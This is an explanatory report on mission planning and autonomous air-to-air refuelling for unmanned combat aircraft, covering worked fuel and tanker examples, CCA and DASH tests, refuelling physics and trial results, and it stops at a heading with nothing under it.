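After the closure, the best plan takes only five minutes longer than the original, but its tightest margin above the reserve has fallen from 20 minutes to five. A headwind that added six minutes to B's flight would use up that margin. If the planner reports only the total time, the person approving the plan won't see that the margin has shrunk.

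If the battery appears while the aircraft are in flight, the planner also has to start from their current positions. Fifty minutes after take-off under the original plan, A has just finished with the bridge and B is halfway through photographing the port. B can carry on to the road and get home after 175 minutes, and A can turn back. The switch works only if both aircraft receive the new plan. If only A receives it, A goes home and neither aircraft watches the road. If only B receives it, both aircraft head for the road and A flies into the closed corridor. Designers therefore have to decide what an aircraft should do when it cannot tell whether its partner has the new plan.

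Replanning too often can also waste fuel. If the software recalculates every few seconds, small changes in the estimated wind can make it swap tasks back and forth, so the aircraft keep turning round. Designers can make the software penalise changes to the plan, or keep the next few minutes of the plan fixed. Both methods also make the aircraft easier for a supervisor to follow.

#### Adding a tanker

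Suppose that at the same moment the commander asks for 60 minutes over the road instead of 30. B would need 205 minutes and A would need 225, so neither could do it without refuelling. A tanker is circling 25 minutes from the port, 20 from the road and 45 from the base. Joining it and refuelling would take 15 minutes. B could refuel before or after watching the road.

If B refuels afterwards, it reaches the road 95 minutes into the flight and the tanker at 175 minutes. It then has 35 minutes of fuel left and is 45 minutes from base, so the aircraft is lost if the hose jams.

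If B refuels first, it reaches the tanker after 80 minutes with 130 minutes of fuel. If refuelling fails, B still has 115 minutes of fuel, enough to watch the road for 15 minutes and get home with its reserve. If it succeeds, B can watch for the full hour. The whole flight takes 225 minutes, ten fewer than if B refuelled afterwards, but B reaches the road 20 minutes later. A commander who expects a convoy to pass at minute 100 might well prefer the riskier order, watching the road first, if the convoy matters enough.

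Both orders satisfy the fuel limit in the formal version, because B lands with its reserve as long as the tanker delivers. That limit is too weak, so the planner has to check at every point that the aircraft could still reach a runway if the next step failed.

The tanker may not have been necessary. If the commander had asked before take-off for the full hour, A could have photographed the bridge and the port in 175 minutes while B watched the road and returned in 160. The total would have been 335 minutes, compared with 315 with the tanker, but the 315 excludes the tanker's own flight and the 45 minutes' worth of fuel it can no longer give to other aircraft. The planner should therefore decide whether to refuel, when, and from which tanker in the same calculation as the tasks.

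### What learned methods change

An engineer can check every step of that example by hand. Learned methods replace some of the steps with a model trained on past or simulated missions. They are most useful where nobody can write a formula for how good an option is, for instance when that depends on how an enemy pilot will react to a manoeuvre. They can also save time, because a model trained on millions of simulated missions may produce a good assignment at once where a full search would take too long.

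The disadvantage is that training gives no guarantee about any particular case. A conventional planner without bugs rejects a route that would cut into the fuel reserve because the reserve is one of its limits. A trained model has only been given low scores for such routes, so it may still propose one in a situation unlike those in its training. A small change in the inputs can also produce a quite different plan, for reasons that are hard to trace. Retraining the model to correct one behaviour may unintentionally change others.

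A sensible compromise is to let the learned model propose a plan and have a conventional program check it for fuel, timing and closed airspace. The check would catch B's late visit to the tanker if someone had written the stricter fuel rule, but it would miss a plan that stays within every limit and does not match what the commander wanted.

### Separating the mission from the flying

The CCA programme's contracts separate mission autonomy from flight control. According to the U.S. Air Force's briefing slides *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025), the aircraft's manufacturer supplies "flight autonomy" for the primary flight functions, while a mission autonomy provider supplies software for the tactical and mission-level functions. Both must comply with A-GRA, which was developed by a consortium that includes the Air Force, along with a kit for writing compliant software (Mobility Engineering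 Technology, *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*). The manufacturer remains responsible for making both kinds of software work together in its aircraft.

This separation lets the Air Force change tactics without modifying the safety-critical code that keeps the aircraft in the air. It also lets the Air Force switch software suppliers quickly. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, a project page for the standard, describes a flight in which Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of the two CCA prototypes, switched in mid-air from Shield AI's Hivemind to Anduril's own software.

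The interface between the flight control and mission software protects the flying much better than it protects the plan. Flight control software can reject a turn that would overstress the wings, but checks on flight limits alone would allow a gentle turn away from the only tanker in range. Someone has to decide which side of the interface enforces the fuel reserve. If it is the mission side, every new supplier has to implement the rule correctly in its own software.

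The U.S. Air Force is buying the mission software through a competition. The Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies in the pool. Three of them, Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, also won options to produce software for the first batch of aircraft. The Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators the combat capability they need, judged partly on their feedback. This could equally favour software whose behaviour pilots find easy to predict or software that merely impresses them.

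### What the software decided in flight tests

In February 2026 Collins's mission autonomy software, Sidekick, flew General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the other CCA prototype. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026), someone switched on the autonomy mode from a ground console, and an operator on the ground then sent the aircraft various commands, which it carried out for more than four hours. Taylor, in *Semi-autonomous Collaborative Combat Aircraft flight conducted using mission autonomy software*, calls them "mission-level commands", which suggests that the operator told the aircraft to do things such as patrol an area, rather than how to move its controls.

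So people chose when the software took over and what it should do next, leaving the software to determine, at most, how to do it. Airforce Technology reported that Collins described the flight as four hours of autonomous operation managed by a person on the ground. The two descriptions are compatible, but a reader who saw only Collins's might think the aircraft had planned a four-hour mission. One flight also could not show much about reliability, and a YFQ-42A crashed that April.

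In *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, the U.S. Air Force announced the Sidekick flight and said that both Collins and Shield AI had started semi-autonomous flight testing, with Shield AI's Hivemind software on the YFQ-44A. But Air Force Times, covering the same announcement, quoted an Anduril executive who looked forward to flying the aircraft with that software "very soon". The Air Force seems to have described the integration as slightly further along than it was. By July, Hivemind was flying on the YFQ-44A, according to Halldale's *Air Force Awards Contract for Autonomous Aircraft Software*.

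Southern Maryland News Net's *U.S. Navy Demonstrates AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a December 2025 Navy test in which Hivemind flew two BQM-177A jets, normally used as aerial targets, off California. A simulated F/A-18 fighter acted as mission lead and assigned the jets patrol areas to defend. When two simulated enemy aircraft approached, Hivemind directed the jets' response within those orders.

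Hivemind chose the manoeuvres and the response, but the mission lead gave it the areas and the task. Veronica Wesson, who led the work for the Navy's planning office, said the flight was "laying the foundation for allowing autonomous mission planning in the future". By her account, the aircraft was fully autonomous but did not yet plan its own mission.

Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that the Hivemind software has since flown several CCA prototypes in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. This involves choosing the spacing, the timing and which aircraft turns where. Shield AI describes the work under its production contract as several aircraft cooperating under human supervision.

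#### The Navy's planning test

The trial closest to mission planning itself took place on 10 September 2026, when the Navy and General Atomics flew an MQ-20 Avenger, a company-owned jet that often stands in for a CCA. They were testing Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP), which connects the Navy's existing planning tools to the software on an unmanned aircraft. When the Navy chose General Atomics for the project, Naval Today's *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (2026) listed what planners should be able to set through CAMP, including the aircraft's behaviour, its rules of engagement and the thresholds at which its software may make a decision.

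The Navy and the company describe the result differently. According to the Navy's account, reported in AVweb's *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft*, people set each aircraft's role, timing, authority and limits, and CAMP translated those into a form the aircraft could use. Ceder (2026), in *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*, similarly wrote that staff planned what to do and when, shared the plan with the aircraft and watched it follow the directions. In this account, CAMP translates plans that people make, which is useful because planners would otherwise need a separate format for each type of aircraft.

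General Atomics claimed in a press release, published by Seapower as *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), that its TacACE software could understand a commander's intent, coordinate a mixed team and use its own judgement to adapt the plan in real time. Operators still defined the objectives, tasks, priorities and rules for coordination, and some of the other participants were simulated.

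Both versions could be true if people wrote the plan and the software adjusted it as the scenario changed. But "adapt" could mean anything from shifting a turning point by a mile to handing a target to another aircraft, and only the second would count as a new assignment in the worked example. The Navy had no product to sell and made the smaller claim, so its version is probably safer to rely on for what the test established.

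#### Preparing for Emerald Flag

The Air Force's plans for Emerald Flag, a large exercise in Florida, show how much planning people still do for these aircraft. In September 2026 Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit is preparing CCA for service, said the exercise would be the first to combine them with a large force of crewed fighters. Trevithick and Altman (2026) quote him in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* as wanting to know whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works properly. In that arrangement a person picks the target, and the aircraft's software works out what to do about it.

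The unit had already practised some of the preparatory steps in July. It serviced, refuelled and armed YFQ-44As on the ground at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, relaunched them, and flew them near crewed aircraft in simulated scenarios, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026).

In early December, two aircraft of each type flew about 1,785 miles from Creech to Florida. Trevithick and Altman point out that the Air Force must have obtained clearances, and they assume that crewed aircraft went along. Neither type can refuel in flight as built, so planners could not use a tanker for extra fuel margin. People evidently settled the most demanding parts of the journey, its timing, airspace and fuel, before the flight.

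### Machine-made plans at headquarters

Planning software also helps staff on the ground coordinate many aircraft at once. The Air Force tested this in 2025 in three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The software proposed plans, and people made the final decisions. Officials claimed that in the first experiment, held that summer, the software made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made.

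In DASH 2, the software had the narrow job of choosing the best available weapon system for a given target. Six companies and an Air Force team watched officers work unaided, then had two weeks to build tools to help them. In an official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone, with accuracy "on par" with human performance.

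Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the same programme, was less satisfied. He said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the tools had produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the tools' plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensor suits the weather. He wanted people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

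The two accounts need not contradict each other, since people under pressure also make plans that don't work. But equal accuracy is less reassuring when the software produces so many more plans. Henley writes that two of the companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. She also writes that in one case, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. At 70%, a batch of 6,000 would contain 1,800 invalid ones. An officer who spent a minute checking each option for one problem would need five hours, so checking the plans may take up the time the software saves in writing them. A tool that offered only its best three options for each problem would be easier to supervise.

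In DASH 3, held that September, the tools had to produce whole courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. The software weighed risk, fuel, time and routes, much as in the worked example but with many more aircraft. According to the official results in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the best tool's plans were 97% viable, compared with 48% for plans people made in about 19 minutes.

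The official figures for speed do not quite agree. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said that the software took less than a minute and that it was up to 90% faster. Cutting 19 minutes by 90% leaves nearly two minutes, so one of the figures is imprecise. The difference hardly matters in practice, because either would be a large improvement.

The comparison of quality is more of a problem because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. A fair comparison would match the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with typical human performance. Ohlund himself gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress, and the participants had to use unclassified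 stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up all the briefing data so that its software could read it.

Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for use, and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. The experiment's simulation also could not fully model weather, so the organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The score of 97% in DASH 3 is therefore poor evidence that the tools had stopped making the kind of subtle error Claude described in DASH 2, where a sensor did not suit the weather.

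## How does an aircraft refuel in flight without a pilot?

An unmanned aircraft refuels in a series of stages, although a mission plan can treat refuelling as a single stop of perhaps 15 minutes. In each stage, the aircraft has to measure something, control something and break off under certain conditions. Engineers have mostly copied the sequence that human pilots use, so that crewed and unmanned aircraft can share tankers. *Standardizing Automated Air-to-Air Refuelling* (McLaughlin and Pilling, 2018) describes draft procedures of this kind, which an international working group had submitted to NATO. NASA also followed crewed practice in 2006, when it used an F/A-18 fighter with a pilot on board as a stand-in for an unmanned receiver. *Autonomous Airborne Refueling Demonstration, Phase I Flight-Test Results* (Dibley, Allen and Nabaa, 2007) sets out the positions that aircraft flew through.

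The table follows one probe-and-drogue refuelling. The rendezvous distances come from the draft procedures, and the later distances come from the NASA aircraft. Entries without numbers are based on ordinary practice in crewed refuelling.

| Stage | The aircraft measures | It controls | What ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous | The tanker's position, received by radio | Course, height and speed, to reach a point 460 m behind the tanker and 300 m below | No radio link, or poor navigation data |
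| Joining formation | Distance and direction to the tanker | A slow approach to a trailing position 21 m behind the drogue | Drifting out of position |
| Waiting | The drogue's position, by camera | A steady place 6 m behind the drogue | The camera cannot lock on, or the drogue swings too much |
| Closing | Offset between probe and drogue, and closing speed | Alignment, and forward speed of about 0.5 m/s | The probe is too far off centre near the drogue |
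| Contact | How far the probe has gone in | Enough forward speed to latch and open the valve | No latch |
| Fuel transfer | Hose length, fuel flow and tank levels | A steady place about 3 m further forward | Full tanks, a leak or a swinging hose |
| Separation | Distance behind the tanker | A straight path backwards | The probe does not release |
| Emergency breakaway | Height and distance from the tanker | A rapid increase in both | The aircraft are safely apart |

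To rendezvous, the two aircraft first join the same radio network. The receiver's computer calculates the intercept, whereas in crewed refuelling a controller can direct the receiver to the tanker. The receiver stops its approach well short of the tanker so that the operator can check the navigation before the aircraft get closer.

Under the draft procedures, the tanker's crew, or its operator if nobody is on board, commands each move to the next position, and the software flies it. The receiver's operator can override these commands. McLaughlin and Pilling warn that the aircraft responds almost instantly, so operators must know exactly what a command will do before they send it. They think a single command, "Tank", might eventually be enough for the whole sequence.

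NASA's software took over from the pilot near the trailing position. It moved up behind the drogue's estimated average position, waited until the camera locked on, then began to follow the drogue's actual movements. The probe must meet the drogue with enough speed to open the valve inside it. *Terminal Iterative Learning Control for Autonomous Aerial Refueling under Aerodynamic Disturbances* (Dai, Quan and colleagues, 2018) gives a reasonable range for this speed as about 0.5 to 1 metre per second.

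After contact, the receiver keeps moving forward while the tanker's reel winds in the slack, until the hose reaches the part of its travel where fuel can flow. A pilot climbs slightly during this movement to preserve the hose's natural curve, but NASA's software stayed at the drogue's average height and ended up 1.7 to 2.6 metres too low. Too sharp an angle between the hose and the drogue can damage the probe or pull the drogue off.

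The incoming fuel also changes how the receiver flies. Suppose a ten-tonne aircraft takes two tonnes of fuel into a tank one metre ahead of its centre of gravity. At the same speed it now needs 20% more lift, and its centre of gravity has moved forward by about 17 centimetres. The aircraft has to raise its nose, add thrust and adjust its tail to stay balanced while the probe is still in the drogue. These changes happen over minutes, so they are easier to handle than a sudden movement of the drogue. However, a controller tuned for the lighter aircraft may respond too slowly in the heavier one.

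To separate, the receiver backs straight out. The Navy planned for the X-47B, an unmanned test jet, to then move to a "reform" position off the tanker's other wing, according to Frink in *Northrop Grumman and U.S. Navy test autonomous aerial refueling*.

### Finding the tanker and the drogue

Satellite positioning guides most of the approach. The tanker measures and transmits its position, and the receiver subtracts its own to find where the two aircraft are relative to each other. Much of the error in a satellite position comes from the atmosphere and the satellites. Two aircraft close together share that error, so it largely cancels. Inertial sensors, which track acceleration and rotation, fill the gaps between satellite readings. On NASA's F/A-18, the remaining error had a standard deviation of about 9 centimetres sideways and 11 vertically.

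This is the accuracy of the two aircraft's relative position, and the software still has to calculate where the probe tip is. If the tip is five metres ahead of the receiver's antenna, an error of one degree in the measured pitch angle shifts the tip's calculated position by about 9 centimetres.

Satellite positioning also doesn't locate the drogue, which hangs on a flexible hose. In NASA flights with a 13-metre hose, the drogue's resting height changed by about two metres between 195 and 295 knots (Hansen, Murray and Campos, 2005, *The NASA Dryden Flight Test Approach to an Aerial Refueling System*). The team considered putting a satellite antenna on the drogue but rejected the idea. The antenna would have needed a battery or a power cable inside the fuel-filled hose, its weight might have changed the drogue's motion, and it would have had to survive repeated contacts.

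The receiver therefore uses a camera for the final approach. In the system that Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, tested in simulation, a neural network finds the drogue's centre and four points on its rim. Since the software knows the drogue's real diameter, it can calculate the distance from its apparent size:

distance = *f* × *D* / 2*a*

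Here *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels, *D* is the drogue's diameter and *a* is the radius of the rim in the image. With the simulated camera (1,616 pixels) and drogue (1.1 metres), the rim's radius is about 148 pixels at six metres and 30 pixels at 30 metres. A one-pixel error changes the calculated distance by about 4 centimetres at six metres and about 1 metre at 30 metres. The camera is therefore most accurate at close range, where accuracy matters most.

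The software uses a Kalman filter to combine the measurements. The filter predicts where the drogue should be and corrects the prediction with each new reading, giving more weight to whichever of the two is less uncertain. Suppose the prediction puts the drogue 10 centimetres to the right, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and the camera puts it 30 centimetres to the right, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The camera reading gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 26 centimetres to the right.

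Image-based visual servoing is an alternative that steers the aircraft to bring the drogue to the right place in the camera image. *An Image Based Visual Servo Method for Probe-and-Drogue Autonomous Aerial Refueling* (2023) reports successful docking with this approach in simulation, even with errors in the estimated position and orientation.

Lighting is a problem for any camera. When NASA filmed the drogue to measure its motion, shadows made its centre impractical to track across different cameras, and the team repainted it to reduce glare. Jang and colleagues trained their network on computer-generated images, so their results cannot show how well it would work in real sunlight, cloud or darkness.

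### The last few metres

*Autonomous helicopter aerial refueling* (2025) treats docking as a mathematical problem in which the software must find a path, a set of control movements and an arrival time at which the probe's motion matches the drogue's to within a small tolerance. The drogue moves unpredictably, and both it and the flexible hose move quickly, which is why Ren and Quan (2024), in *Progress in modeling and control of probe-and-drogue autonomous aerial refueling*, call probe and drogue the most challenging refuelling method. Even in light turbulence, Hansen and colleagues saw the drogue move by as much as 60 centimetres, about its own diameter, without settling.

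The air flowing around the receiver's nose, known as the bow wave, makes docking harder by pushing the drogue aside. When NASA's F/A-18 was about 2.4 metres away, the drogue began to move right, shifting 15 to 30 centimetres. Its upward movement peaked at about 30 centimetres on average. At the aircraft's closing speed, the software had roughly five seconds to respond.

Five seconds is a short time for an aircraft to move sideways, because it has to bank first and then level out again. The fighter in Jang and colleagues' simulation took about 1.4 seconds to complete 63% of a commanded change in bank angle. NASA's controller flew very smoothly, but it was often too slow to follow the drogue once the bow wave reached it.

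A faster controller may not solve the problem, because the strength of the push depends on where the probe is relative to the drogue. Each correction therefore moves the target again. Dai and colleagues note that NATO guidance treats chasing the drogue as dangerous, since it can lead to overcorrection. They propose aiming at a fixed point where the drogue is likely to end up:

aim point = resting position + expected push + correction for the receiver's own tracking error

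After each attempt, the software revises the expected push:

new estimate = *k* × old estimate + (1 − *k*) × push on the last attempt

The constant *k* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose *k* is 0.5, the first estimate is zero and the push is always 40 centimetres. The next three estimates are then 20, 30 and 35 centimetres. The method learned quickly in simulation, but in flight it would need several close approaches to learn from, and conditions might differ between them. On NASA's sixth attempt, the drogue moved differently than on any of the previous five. Starting with a good estimate from earlier flights would probably help more than learning from scratch behind the tanker.

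Other researchers have tried to make the drogue steerable. *An Autonomous Aerial Refueling Controllable Drogue With Adjustable Strut Angle* (2024) describes a drogue that changes the angle of its struts, which significantly reduced its swing in wind tests. *A Cooperative Control Method for Wide-Range Maneuvering* (2024) simulates a steerable drogue that moved over a range of more than six metres and stayed within 10 centimetres of its intended path. A steerable drogue would make the receiver's task easier, but it needs power and moving parts at the end of the hose, which raises some of the problems that discouraged NASA from fitting an antenna there.

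### The chance of hitting the basket

A simple model shows how accurate the receiver has to be. Suppose the probe's sideways and vertical errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation, σ. The probability density of missing the centre by a distance *r* is then (*r*/σ²) × exp(−*r*²/2σ²). Integrating this from zero to the capture radius, *R*, gives the probability of success:

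P = 1 − exp(−*R*²/2σ²)

With a capture radius of 0.30 metres, the probability of capture is about 86% for σ = 0.15 metres and about 99% for σ = 0.10 metres. Reducing the typical error by a third cuts failures from about one in seven to one in 90. The radius matters just as much as the error. NASA's software used a stricter radius of 0.24 metres, which would lower the probability to about 72% for σ = 0.15 metres.

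Jang and colleagues' simulation gives a rough check on the model. They ran four versions of their controller 50 times each, counting a run as a success if the probe crossed the plane of the drogue within 0.30 metres of its centre. The basic version succeeded 34 times, with a median error of 0.231 metres, and the best version 45 times, with a median error of 0.175 metres. For those medians, the model gives success rates of 69% and 87%, close to the simulated 68% and 90%.

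The best version did better because it allowed for measurement errors and unpredictable movement of the drogue and receiver. It treated the target as a window extending 39 centimetres either side of the centre. In the sideways direction, it reserved 12 centimetres for the errors and 27 for the movement, so the planned path had to end within about 3 millimetres of the centre. The drawback was more vigorous steering, with the typical roll command rising from 0.22 to 0.48 degrees.

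The model's most important omission is a consistent error in one direction, which a bow wave can cause. With σ = 0.10 metres, a steady offset of 0.20 metres lowers the probability of success from 99% to about 79%. Gusts can also produce large errors more often than under a normal distribution, and sideways and vertical errors may differ or be correlated. The model also leaves out the closing speed, the angle of the probe, whether the probe latches, and whether a failed attempt misses cleanly or strikes the rim.

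The simulation leaves out some of the same things. It assumes calm air and a tanker flying straight and level, and it ends before the probe latches or any fuel flows. Its drogue is also wider than the 32-inch (0.81-metre) basket used in the NASA flights, according to the Air Force Flight Test Center's *August 30, 2006*. A 90% rate of well-centred crossings therefore doesn't mean the aircraft would get fuel 90% of the time.

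Most of these control and vision results come from simulation, although the steerable drogue was tested in wind. *Autonomous Aerial Refueling Ground Test Demonstration* describes a ground test that included a real sensor. DefenceTalk reported that the best control method in NASA's later flights connected on all 18 attempts, with a safety pilot on board.

### Refuelling by flying boom

With a flying boom, the receiver only has to hold its position in a small space below and behind the tanker, within limits on the boom's length and angle. The boom disconnects if the receiver moves outside those limits.

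Dibley and colleagues considered probe-and-drogue refuelling much harder than boom refuelling. Both methods require the receiver to hold its position accurately, but probe and drogue also requires it to find and follow a freely moving target. They cite a 2005 test in which a simple control system held position accurately enough for boom refuelling in straight flight and in a turn, although neither aircraft could refuel. Boeing (2007) reported that a Learjet standing in for an unmanned aircraft had guided itself up to a KC-135R tanker and manoeuvred around it.

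The boom is rigid and heavy, and can damage the receiver if either aircraft moves suddenly. The receiver also flies close beneath the tanker, so an unexpected climb can cause a collision.

An unmanned boom tanker would need software to steer the boom, or a remote operator working through a video link with some delay. An ordinary drogue needs no steering, so it is the easier method for an unmanned tanker, even though the boom is easier for an unmanned receiver. The Navy's unmanned tanker, the MQ-25A, uses a hose and drogue.

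The mechanical connections are already standard. NATO's *Air-to-Air (Aerial) Refuelling Equipment* (2022) covers the boom and its socket, and its *Air-to-Air (Aerial) Refueling Equipment* (2016) covers the probe and drogue. But McLaughlin and Pilling pointed out in 2018 that unmanned refuelling also needs common data messages and agreed requirements for navigation accuracy and reliability, which NATO had yet to define.

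### What an unmanned tanker has to do

An unmanned tanker has to fly steadily, warn the receiver before it changes course, and operate the hose within narrow speed limits. On the refuelling pod that Hansen and colleagues tested, the tanker could extend the hose at 175 to 250 knots but retract it only at 175 to 210 knots. At higher speeds, the drogue rode close to the tanker and sometimes hit it during retraction. At lower speeds, the small air turbine that powered the reel turned too slowly. The software has to enforce these limits even when flying faster would get the tanker home sooner.

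When the receiver makes contact, it pushes the drogue forward, and the reel must wind in the slack hose. Otherwise, a wave can run along the hose and whip the drogue against the probe. A crewed tanker may have someone watching the hose, but an unmanned one needs cameras and sensors that measure the hose's length and tension. Its software must also stop the fuel transfer before the tanker uses up its own reserve, even if the receiver needs more.

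A hose that won't retract is a serious problem for a tanker that has to land on a ship. The usual last resort is to cut the hose and drop it over a clear area. For an unmanned tanker, designers have to decide whether the software may do this by itself if the data link to the operator has failed.

An unmanned tanker also needs an exception to the ordinary lost-link response. If it turned for home as soon as the link failed, it could pull the hose sideways while a fighter was still attached. It should instead fly straight until the receiving aircraft has backed out, so it must be able to detect the separation without the operator's help.

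### Hazards and abort rules

The drogue often hits the receiving aircraft even when a pilot is at the controls. Dibley and colleagues list past damage including dented skin panels, broken airflow sensors, and cracked or broken canopies. The breakaway and lost-link rules in the table come from the draft NATO procedures, and the other three are typical precautions from crewed refuelling.

| Hazard | How it can happen | Abort rule |
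|---|---|---|
| Collision | The receiver closes too fast, or the tanker turns or slows unexpectedly | Either operator calls a breakaway, and the aircraft separate in both height and distance |
| Hose whip | The reel fails to take up slack | Do not make contact if the reel is not responding; if already in contact, back out slowly and straight |
| Broken probe | A whipping hose or a sideways pull snaps the tip, which may stay in the drogue | Stop the fuel and separate; the receiver heads for a runway and the tanker stops using that hose |
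| Fuel leak | The probe seals badly, or a valve is damaged | Stop the fuel, separate and keep the receiver's engine clear of the spray |
| Lost link in close formation | Equipment fails, or an enemy jams the signal | The receiver descends 300 m and turns 30 degrees away from the tanker's last known position |

The lost-link rule is sensible for a receiver waiting behind the tanker, because descending keeps the aircraft apart even if the tanker has turned since it last transmitted its position. But a receiver with its probe in the drogue presumably has to back straight out first, because turning immediately could break the probe. The draft procedures cover only one tanker and one receiver, so they include no rule for when another aircraft is waiting below.

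Some aborts have to be automatic because the last few metres take only seconds. Once the probe had passed a set distance from the drogue, NASA's software declared a miss if the probe left the capture radius before it had gone far enough in. The aircraft then backed away and froze its sideways and vertical commands so that it wouldn't chase a swinging drogue.

The engineers made the rule strict on purpose. On one attempt the software declared a miss, but the drogue centred itself on the probe as the aircraft slowed down, and a looser rule would have allowed the connection. The engineers preferred missing a possible connection to declaring a false capture, in which the aircraft would keep moving forward without being connected and might hit the drogue. However, a strict rule leads to more attempts, and each one uses fuel.

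## What have the refuelling trials shown?

Two unmanned aircraft have taken or given fuel in flight in the main refuelling programmes since 2006. The US Navy's X-47B took fuel from a crewed tanker in April 2015, and T1, a prototype of the MQ-25, gave fuel to three types of crewed aircraft in 2021. None of the trials in the table passed fuel between unmanned aircraft. People have called nearly all of this work "autonomous" or "automatic" refuelling, although the software did a different part of the job each time.

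| Trial | What the software flew | Result | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA and DARPA, 2006–07 | A fighter, as receiver | 2 connections in 6 attempts; later 18 in 18 with the best method | A safety pilot sat in the fighter, and a crew flew the tanker |
| NASA and DARPA, ended 2012 | Two Global Hawks, as tanker and receiver | Close formation, no contact | Monitored both aircraft from the ground |
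| X-47B, 2015 | The receiver | One transfer of more than 4,000 lb | Flew the tanker, and monitored the receiver from the ground |
| Airbus automated boom, from 2017 | The boom only | 120 contacts without fuel in the campaign that ended in 2020 | Flew both aircraft and monitored the boom |
| MQ-25 T1, 2021 | The tanker | Fuel for three types of aircraft | Flew the receivers into contact, and monitored the tanker from the ground |
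| Airbus drone receivers, 2023 | Four target drones | Approach to about 45 m, no contact | Flew the tanker |

### Receivers that fly themselves

NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested the receiver's side of refuelling with a fighter that had a pilot on board. Their first series had nine flights, and the engineers left all six attempts at contact until the last flight, on 30 August 2006. Two attempts succeeded. In the other four, the fighter backed away without hitting the drogue, as the engineers intended when they set a strict abort rule.

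The 2007 flights used improved software. DefenceTalk's figure of 18 connections in 18 attempts comes from this series, which also included contacts in a turn and with the drogue swinging through about 1.5 metres. Eighteen out of 18 is far better than two out of six, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. The figure is also for the best control method, which the testers may have singled out after seeing the results. Because the safety pilot could take over at any point, the flights could not show how a fault would affect an aircraft with nobody on board.

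NASA and DARPA then tried to refuel one unmanned Global Hawk from another. They reversed the usual arrangement by flying the receiver in front, trailing the hose, and the tanker behind with the probe. The tanker would have pumped the fuel forward. This moves the difficult flying to the tanker, so an air force could fit the most precise guidance to a few tankers instead of every receiver.

On the last flight, in May 2012, the aircraft spent about two and a half hours together at a height of 13.7 kilometres, mostly with 30 metres or less between the probe and the drogue, but never connected. DARPA had expected only one attempt in six to succeed, because the Global Hawk's design favours endurance over quick manoeuvres, but its final analysis raised the estimate to 60%. That figure is a prediction from formation flying, so it is weaker evidence than a count of real contacts would be. An aircraft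 with three tries would connect about 94% of the time if attempts were independent, but they probably aren't, since the rough air that spoils one approach is usually still there for the next.

The X-47B showed that an unmanned aircraft can take on fuel in flight. On 22 April 2015, off the coast of Maryland and Virginia, it flew behind a converted Boeing 707, put its probe into the tanker's drogue and received more than 4,000 pounds (1.8 tonnes) of fuel. A crew flew the tanker, and operators on the ground monitored the X-47B. This was autonomous refuelling in the fullest sense, because software flew the receiving aircraft into contact with no pilot on board to intervene. But one completed transfer is not enough to estimate a success rate, and the X-47B was a demonstrator that never entered service.

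In 2016 the Navy shifted its plans for a carrier-based unmanned aircraft from combat to refuelling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *MQ-25 Stingray* (2026), a briefing for Congress. Its next aircraft would be a tanker, so there was no obvious follow-up to the X-47B's experience of receiving fuel.

### Automation on a crewed tanker

Airbus first automated the flying boom. Cameras and software on the tanker locate the receiver's socket and steer the boom into it, which a human operator normally does by hand. The operator monitors the contact, and pilots fly both aircraft. Airbus made its first automatic contacts in 2017 with a Portuguese F-16, and in 2020 it reported completing a campaign with 120 "dry" contacts, in which the boom connected but no fuel flowed. In 2022, Spanish authorities certified the system on the A330 tanker for use in daylight only.

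The automated boom is closer to routine service than anything else in the table because it has been certified. It also automates the least, since the receiver's pilot still holds position and the tanker's crew can still stop the contact. It is limited to daylight, which is unsurprising because it depends on cameras.

In March 2023 Airbus turned to unmanned receivers. It launched four small target drones one after another from the Spanish coast and passed control of them from a ground station to an A310 tanker, where software guided them towards the refuelling position. Over almost six hours, the drones came within about 45 metres of the tanker. They stopped well short of the stage of the approach where the bow wave and the swinging drogue cause trouble. NASA's fighter, by comparison, waited about six metres behind the drogue before its final approach.

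The Airbus method could suit cheap receivers, because one set of sensors and computers on the tanker could serve many of them. However, each receiver depends on a data link to the tanker during the approach. It would need enough equipment of its own to get away safely if it lost the link at close range, which reduces the saving.

### What T1 did in 2021

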